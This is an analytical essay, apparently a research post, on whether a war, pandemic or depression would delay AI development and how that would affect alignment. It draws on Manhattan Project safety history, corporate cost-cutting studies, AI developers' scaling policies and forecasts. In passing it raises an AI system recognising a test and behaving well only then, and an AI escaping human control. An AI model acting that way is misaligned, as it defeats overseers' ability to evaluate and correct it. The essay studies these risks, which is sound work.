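Secrecy slows imitators. Gross found that new technical words from sealed patents became common in books and other patents only after the government released the sealed patents in 1945. A state project that kept its people and methods apart could stretch the usual lead of a few months into a longer one, and its managers could spend some of that time on safety. They could not count on the longer lead, though, since a spy like Klaus Fuchs can undo years of secrecy. Stolen model weights would save a rival more work than the bomb design Fuchs passed on, because the weights are the finished product.

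If a government merged its AI companies into a single project, it would also end the race between them and face only foreign rivals. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, but work at Los Alamos did not slow after Allied intelligence found, by the end of 1944, that Germany, its main foreign rival, was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is the only scientist known to have left at that point on grounds of conscience.

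The Pentagon does not seem to want a single AI project. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, and the department now buys from several. That gives the companies a military reason to compete as well as a commercial one.

Armed forces need equipment that behaves predictably, which may be the best reason to expect some benefit for alignment. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A general who shared those worries might fund interpretability research. The Pentagon has also signed agreements with Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, both of which favour models whose inner workings others can inspect, according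 to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Outside researchers could study published versions of such models even if the military kept its own uses secret.

But soldiers also count obedience as part of reliability. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI's military customers asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that never refuses an order may be easier to control in one sense, but it would also carry out reckless orders. Obedience tests are also weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act when nobody was checking.

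The history of nuclear weapons shows that a military can do well on a safety problem it takes seriously, but that progress can be slow. Since 1968 American designers have had to show that an accidental explosion at any one point in a warhead has less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off even a tiny nuclear blast. In 1974 engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory warned that some older weapons might not be safe in a fire or a crash, but the air force kept one of the most worrying missiles on bombers ready for take-off until 1990. That year Congress had three outside physicists with security clearances review the safety of the whole arsenal. Congress could order a similar review of a secret AI project if enough independent researchers had kept up with the technology to do it.

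## Case studies of risk-taking in emergencies

Outside reviewers can warn a government that an AI system is dangerous, but the people in charge decide whether to run it anyway, and a disaster could make them accept more risk.

Suppose that running an advanced AI system today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and that developers wait until it falls to a level they accept. If they accept 10%, they wait about 6.6 years. Now suppose a disaster gives safety researchers an extra year of work, so the risk is 18% when development resumes. Developers who still accept 10% wait 5.6 years and launch at the same risk as before. If the disaster has made them willing to accept 15%, they wait only 1.7 years and launch at 15%.

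Real developers don't follow such a simple rule. Some would launch as soon as a system was ready, in which case the extra year of safety work would lower the risk directly. But the more that worry about risk delays a launch, the more it matters how much risk people accept. One commenter in 2013 guessed that hardship makes people accept more technological risk. The records of weapons programmes and of companies short of money provide some evidence on this.

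### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb to fuse light atoms and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere.

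*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe recalled the concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Bethe, Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could react and found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

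Compton and Oppenheimer were worried about a German bomb, so they pressed ahead with the project while they tried to quantify the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes, so the Americans were hurrying to beat a rival that had largely dropped out.

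Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. The best-known account of the calculation is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, the first atomic test.

For a nuclear fire to spread, hot air must release energy faster than it loses it. It loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they fly past nuclei, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at the temperatures involved, so Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst, that the nuclei react nearly every time they touch. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at tens of billions of degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Konopinski and his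 colleagues thought no bomb they were considering could heat enough air that far.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) found the safety margin uncomfortably thin. It called it unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but said that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable. In October 1945 Teller had told Fermi that the risk was greater at the Trinity test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists at Trinity had to extrapolate further from known facts.

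Later checks agreed with them. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan includes, says that Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from scratch in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. In the 1970s scientists at Livermore found that a reaction could spread through the oceans only if the water held 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does. Starting the reaction would also take a bomb at least several hundred thousand times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

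### Compton's threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on a conversation with Compton. By her account, Compton had decided to drop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. She quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

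If this is right, the leaders of a wartime project set a very strict limit and were prepared to lose the war rather than exceed it. But the evidence is weak. Buck wrote 14 years after the test. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. The article also gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible.

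Bethe may have made the physicists sound more certain than they were. Wellerstein thinks that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and was probably playing down the concern that remained in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted. Wellerstein accepts part of that argument.

The episode is encouraging because the physicists took an alarming idea seriously in the middle of a war, assigned good people to study it and kept checking their work. But the people who wanted to build the bomb also judged whether it was safe, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from questioning them. In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about exploding a bomb under water. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for taking even the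 slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

### Hazards the weapons programmes accepted

Managers in the same programmes were less careful about dangers that threatened fewer people. The Hanford plant in Washington state extracted plutonium by dissolving uranium fuel from its reactors, which released radioactive iodine into the air. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so the plant could have avoided most of the pollution by storing the fuel for a few months first. In the rush to make plutonium, it often waited much less. According to a later reconstruction, Hanford released about 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 between the end of 1944 and the end of 1947. The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident released fewer than 30.

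Hanford's iodine emissions fell as managers stored the fuel for longer before processing it. Then, in December 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual three months or so, because the air force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. About a quarter of the iodine remains after 16 days, compared with less than a thousandth after 90. This "Green Run" released about 8,000 curies of iodine, and the government kept it secret from people living downwind until 1986.

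Two deaths at Los Alamos suggest that risky habits formed in an emergency can persist after it ends. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy metal brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core and briefly started a chain reaction. He died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues an experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver instead of the required spacers to hold two parts of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then began running such experiments by remote control instead of by hand.

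An AI company that relaxed its testing during a war might likewise wait for an accident before tightening it again. Slotin's colleagues could learn from his death because the accident was confined to one room, but if an AI escaped human control, people might not get the chance to improve their safety procedures.

### Companies short of money

In a depression, safety can get worse without anyone deciding to be reckless. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents the following year. When an airline's operating margin (the share of revenue it keeps as operating profit) fell by five percentage points, its accident rate tended to rise by about 5%. The link was strongest for smaller airlines.

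Bad managers might cause both losses and crashes, so Rose's result doesn't prove that lack of money made flying more dangerous. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw addressed this problem in a study of workplace injuries. They used events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety, including a temporary American tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad and debt that happened to fall due during the financial crisis of 2008. Injury rates fell after windfalls and rose when cash became scarce. Companies with more debt also had higher injury rates.

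Pressure from investors may have a similar effect on healthy companies. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in years when a company met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, compared with about one in 27 in other years. Managers trying to reach a forecast may rush work or cut spending on safety.

These effects are modest. If the airline result carried over to AI, a five-point fall in margins would raise a 20% risk of catastrophe to 21%. But regulators, insurers and decades of crash investigations kept airlines careful, and AI developers have much less of this. AI developers could also save a lot at once by cutting safety work, for example by switching off their monitors, though a company with idle chips in a slump would save little by doing so.

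### What AI developers have written about competitors

Developers have also said in writing how rivals would affect their caution. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to pause training temporarily if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy required specific safeguards at each capability level, and that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level.

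In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

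The change was smaller than it looked, because the old promise was never completely binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change wrote that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in some situations, mostly those involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies, roughly, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress.

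| Situation | What Anthropic promises | How a disaster could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead | A war that destroyed rivals' data centres could make the promise apply, and one that hit Anthropic could end it |
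| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does | Evidence would be hard to get if rivals worked in secret |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | Companies might publish less about their safeguards |

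The first two promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing. A war would make that harder, especially if governments classified the work, so Anthropic might have no duty to delay when caution mattered most. The policy does not cover a company running out of money. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but in an emergency that decision would depend on the judgement of people under great pressure.

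The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. By contrast, in its 2018 charter OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. OpenAI has never publicly invoked that promise. The promise would also be hard to keep if the project were in an enemy country, since a government at war would be unlikely to let a company help an enemy laboratory.

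In November, Anthropic was more cautious than these clauses required. Besides the six-week training delay, it paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic took these steps less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it might have been expected to try hardest to please investors.

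Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that shares rose on the news. Technology shares were already recovering that week, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Still, this is a useful counterexample to the idea that financial markets always reward haste. Anthropic had just raised tens of billions of dollars, so a better test would be a company that had to choose between delaying a release and paying its debts.

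In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while hoping its good example will improve the rest of the industry, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, caution is already too low, even before a disaster that might reduce it further.

### Emergencies that made people more careful

Rules have also become stricter during hard times. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year, during the Depression, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The law was a response to the drug disaster, though, rather than to the Depression.

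Los Alamos changed its methods after Slotin's death for a similar reason, and so did OpenAI after its agents attacked another company. A technology's own accidents seem to make people more careful with it. A war or financial crash would not have this effect, and might even draw attention away from AI's dangers, unless AI had helped cause the disaster, for instance through a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

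Some people have resisted pressure to take risks during an outside emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines at record speed but still tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers. In September 2020 the heads of nine rival companies promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and worked. The next month the US Food and Drug Administration asked companies for safety data covering a median of two months after volunteers' last dose, despite objections from the White House. Russia, however, had approved a vaccine in August, before large trials.

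The vaccine case is probably the best reason to doubt that emergencies always make people reckless. But the American regulator already had the legal power to refuse approval, experienced staff and an accepted kind of trial to ask for. The companies also knew that a harmful vaccine would put people off the others. In 2026, the United States had no regulator with comparable powers over AI developers, and there was no accepted trial of that kind for AI.

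### When nobody can calculate the risk

The Manhattan Project physicists had a great advantage over anyone deciding whether to restart AI development. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but they could put the worst plausible value into equations they trusted. AI researchers have no comparable worst case for how a more capable model will behave. Assuming that it will do whatever harm it can is useful as a warning, but gives no estimate of how likely that harm is. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, a problem the physicists did not have with air.

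Even good calculations can be wrong. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion equal to about six million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. So a calculated risk of three in a million is reassuring only if the chance of a mistake in the calculation is also tiny.

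AI estimates are nowhere near that precise. Those Gan mentions range from 5%, about 17,000 times Compton's supposed limit, to 75%, which is 250,000 times the limit. Nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. In the July version of its policy, the company admits that it can't say in much detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

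Because of this uncertainty, an emergency can reduce caution in a second way. A general who wanted to explode a bomb in 1945 could not change the rate at which hot air loses energy, but a government that badly wanted to restart AI development could choose advisers who sincerely believed the risk was low. It could then launch a system without ever deciding to accept more risk.

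## Forecasts and expert judgement

Many forecasters have estimated the chance of a war, pandemic or depression, and some have estimated the chance that one would delay AI. Hardly any have estimated whether the delay would help alignment, and the few opinions on that question come mostly from forum posts.

### The odds of a disaster that delays AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of delay. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, but they wrote the paper in a personal capacity. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would all have to happen for it to exist by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the others had gone well, and multiplied those chances to get 0.4%.

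Three of the ten items are about avoiding an involuntary delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70% chance that war would not delay transformative AGI past the deadline, 90% for pandemics and 95% for a severe depression. Multiplied together, these give 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one disaster would delay it past the deadline. Two other items, on regulation and on AI systems that advise slowing down, imply a 37% chance of a deliberate delay.

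Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the disaster figures substantially. The last two columns of this table show reduced figures, assuming each risk is spread evenly over 20 years.

| Disaster | How they reached the figure | Chance of delay, 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% chance of a severe war, 75% chance that it causes the delay | 30% | 16% | 8.5% |
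| Pandemic | 5% for a natural one, 5% for an engineered one | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Depression | 10% chance of a depression, 50% chance that it causes the delay | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| At least one | | 40% | 23% | 12% |

The war figure relies mostly on other people's forecasts about Taiwan. In 2021 six superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) gave a 14% chance of a conflict there with at least 100 deaths within five years, which is equivalent to 36% within 15 years at a constant rate. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a world war, then settled on 40% for a severe war of any kind because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely. They thought even a bloodless invasion would probably cut off TSMC's chips for years, since its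 plants need foreign materials, parts and software.

They expected most pandemics to have much less effect. They put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza at about 18% over 20 years, but the chance that a natural pandemic would delay AI past 2042 at only 5%. The large gap between these figures is consistent with patent records from 1918 and the record of AI research in 2020. The estimate for an engineered pandemic is a compromise within a range of 1% to 12%.

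They judged that the Great Depression was the only slump in about 200 years of American history to slow technology, which gives a 10% chance of another over 20 years. They guessed that half of such slumps would delay AI enough, which brings the chance to 5%. A reader replied that research papers, patents and the size of AI models had kept growing through financial crises, and that perhaps one crisis in ten would cause a serious delay, which would cut the chance to 1%. The growth of industrial laboratories in the 1930s supports the reader, but one in ten seems too low for a crash that starts in the AI industry itself.

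### What readers objected to

Several readers objected, as Yudkowsky had to Christiano's list in 2013, that almost any event looks improbable once someone splits it into enough steps. One pointed out that the paper included events that might derail AI but none that might speed it up. He suggested three: an international race, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting AI on track by 2043 raised the overall estimate from 0.4% to 14%. A war could belong on both lists, since it might destroy chip plants and also start a race.

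The same reader argued that the war estimate assumed a chip industry concentrated in Taiwan, while another step assumed that the world had expanded chip production enormously. If it had, many of the new plants would probably be outside Taiwan. One of the paper's authors called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimated odds of a delay from Taiwan might be too high.

The overall forecast has also become less plausible. It predates the reasoning models and AI agents of 2024 to 2026. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in August 2033, and by July 2026 they expected it in October 2032. Their definition is less demanding than transformative AGI, but the two forecasts are still far apart. The paper's probabilities for its five technical steps multiply to about 1%, so most of its pessimism comes from those steps rather than from disasters. A reader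 who rejects the 0.4% can still use the disaster estimates by adjusting them to a shorter period.

### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

Spreading the risk of war evenly over time may understate the danger in the next few years. In April 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35%. If three quarters of invasions seriously delayed AI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for severe wars, the chance of such a delay starting before 2030 would be 26%, about three times the five-year war figure in the table. But about 800 forecasters elsewhere gave 37% for the next ten years, a much lower yearly risk.

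Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first, would be more useful here. They exist for Taiwan but rarely mention AI. In June 2026, the 19 people who had answered a Metaculus question put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China renounced force and 41% if it did not.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for leaving out a war over Taiwan. When they do include a conflict, they usually assume it would be about AI. In one scenario the post cites, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only because American cyberattacks have hit its AI projects. But China has reasons unrelated to AI for wanting Taiwan, and it might act before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, doesn't mention a war in forecasts that are meant to take everything into account.

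Leaving war out of a forecast could matter a lot. Suppose a forecaster ignores war and gives a 50% chance of AI by 2033. If a war delayed AI well beyond that date in a quarter of possible futures, the chance would fall to about 38%. The new median would be the date by which the forecaster had previously thought AI had a two-thirds chance of arriving.

The post confidently predicts that a war would slow AI by cutting the supply of chips, but its forecast of who would lead afterwards is much less certain. One danger is that China could bargain with a blockade. If American leaders did not yet care much about advanced AI, they might loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, in return for peace. Safety researchers in the leading country would then have less time to spare, even though no chip plant had been damaged.

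The post predicts that if leaders realised the importance of AI during the war, there would be attacks on chip plants and data centres, assassinations, secret government projects and "little room for safety research". It adds that enough mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly. A forecast of delay is therefore uninformative about alignment, because the same conflict over AI would both cause the delay and crowd out safety research.

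A few people expect a war to speed AI up instead. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, another market on Manifold, stood at 18% in December 2025. Its creator wanted to know whether military research would outweigh the damage to chip supplies. A critical reader of the 2023 paper, asked by one of its authors, guessed there was a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The two figures are close, but the market had so little trading that it is barely better evidence than one person's guess. Both figures concern only how soon advanced AI arrives.

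### McGuire's estimate of the harm

Joel McGuire, who forecasts conflicts as a hobby, estimated in *Formosa* (written with Ottinger) that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of the increase, and AI and biological risks together account for the other 0.6.

The nuclear part multiplies a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States would intervene and a 5% chance that the fighting would become nuclear. The rest is about lost cooperation between the United States and China:

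- He averaged the views of experts and superforecasters to get a 7% risk from AI and 3% from biological catastrophes, or 10% together.
- He assumed that people could remove 40% of this risk, that three quarters of that reduction needs international coordination, and that 65% of the coordination depends on the United States and China. That comes to about two percentage points.
- He assumed that an invasion would destroy a third of the prospects for such cooperation, which adds 0.64 points.

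McGuire gives no separate figure for AI. If AI shares the loss in proportion to its 7 points out of 10, it accounts for about 0.45 points. He describes the inputs to this calculation as made-up numbers. The nuclear part also includes the chance that no invasion happens, and if the one-third loss of cooperation does not, the AI share should be cut to about 0.17 points before being added to the nuclear figure.

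The bigger problem is that he leaves out chips. Several readers objected that the effect on chip supply and the timing of AI probably matters more than everything he counted, though they were unsure whether it would be good or bad. One suggested that an invasion might make an agreement on AI more likely. Another gave the hopeful argument that losing the chip plants would delay AI by a couple of years and allow more safety work, but suspected that China would have a larger share of advanced chips after the rebuilding, making the race closer.

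At McAleese's rate, a year of alignment work lowers AI risk by one percentage point, so a war that gave researchers roughly five extra months would cancel McGuire's 0.45-point increase. At Gan's rate, less than a week would be enough. If the war instead set safety work back by several months, the harm would be larger than McGuire's figure. His estimate is therefore better read as the effect of lost cooperation than as a forecast of a war's overall effect on AI risk.

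McGuire also mentions that a war might push both countries to rush AI weapons into use, but he left this out of his figure. Including it would raise the figure.

### When AI progress causes the shock

Most of these forecasts estimate the chance of war and the date of advanced AI separately. Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the two are linked. He uses "takeoff" to mean a period when technology, including military technology, improves very quickly while AI systems automate scientific research.

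He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight even though some possible bargain would leave both sides better off. One reason is that a state may be unable to make a promise its rival can believe. Today nuclear powers keep their promises partly because a rival could retaliate later. If one country's AI were about to give it an overwhelming advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises afterwards, and the country falling behind might prefer to attack while it still could. States also hide what they know about their own strength, and fast progress gives them more to hide. A country could start a war because it wrongly believed its rival was about to make a decisive breakthrough.

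Leaders could also make more mistakes when technology changes faster than they can understand it. Cotton-Barratt does not claim to know how large the danger is, or whether war, misaligned AI or a permanent dictatorship is the biggest risk of a takeoff.

If he is right, a war is most likely to interrupt AI when progress is fast. For example, if fast and slow progress were equally likely, and the chance of war were 40% with fast progress and 10% with slow, four out of five wars would start during fast progress.

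This changes what an involuntary pause would probably look like. A war unrelated to AI might come many years before dangerous AI, while a war over AI would tend to come late in development, when strong models were already running and governments were watching them closely. Lasting damage to the safety field would then have less time to accumulate. But in Gan's model, a pause very late in development does more harm than good because the AI already in use is dangerous. The countries fighting would also know why they wanted AI, so they would be less likely to leave surviving chips to alignment researchers.

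Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would reduce the danger of war. He is more doubtful about temporary pauses, which can make the following period more explosive, especially if some countries keep working in secret. A well-timed pause could still help if people used it to reach a shared understanding of the situation. But a disaster would be well timed only by luck, and a war would make shared understanding very difficult.

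### Forecasts of the effect on alignment

Few people have judged whether the delay from a disaster would help. Cotton-Barratt considers whether nuclear war might be good by stopping humanity before a worse catastrophe, and thinks this unlikely. He expects most people and most technology to survive, but the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less interest in taking care. His argument concerns how cautious people would be when AI development restarted, and he gives no probability for it.

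*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) reaches a similar conclusion about a smaller war. It uses the assumptions of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading American company can slow down and make its AI safe only because it is ahead of its Chinese rival. In its simulation, an invasion cuts the supply of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. If China also steals an American model and progress grows with the square root of compute, an invasion in March 2026 shrinks the American lead to three months, while one in November 2026 leaves a lead of eight months. If progress is proportional to compute, the March invasion eliminates the lead.

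In these cases a safety slowdown becomes unlikely or impossible, even though AI arrives later. The results depend heavily on two inputs, since America keeps its lead without the theft and with square-root progress. The simulation also assumes that the Chinese company's computing power will keep growing about fivefold a year after the invasion, while *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that China would lose chips too. The first invasion date has passed, so the simulation is now useful mainly for its reasoning about the lead.

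*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a hypothetical war that bursts the American AI bubble while China takes the lead. One person discussing it feared that neither country would have a lead that gave it time to fix a misaligned AI. Another expected the loss of trade and attacks on power grids to delay both countries considerably.

Expert opinion on a crash without a war is even thinner. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* asserts that a burst bubble would not dry up funding for effective altruism, but might make people doubt that AGI is near. The first claim looks too confident given how much of the money comes from technology shares. Doubt about AGI could hurt the safety field even if donors stayed rich, because fewer people would choose a career preparing for something they no longer expected.

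There seems to be no survey of AI researchers or superforecasters on whether a war, pandemic or depression would help alignment. The opinions above lean towards the view that it would do harm, but they come from a handful of people who read the same forums and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

The question is also hard to settle in a prediction market, because if a war happened, nobody could observe how AI would have developed without it. One trader made this complaint about the Manifold question on timing, and it applies even more strongly to safety. Forecasters could still answer narrower questions with checkable results. For example, if China invades Taiwan before 2030, how many people will work full-time on AI safety two years later? Will outside groups still have access to the strongest American models? How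 many months will separate the leading American and Chinese developers?
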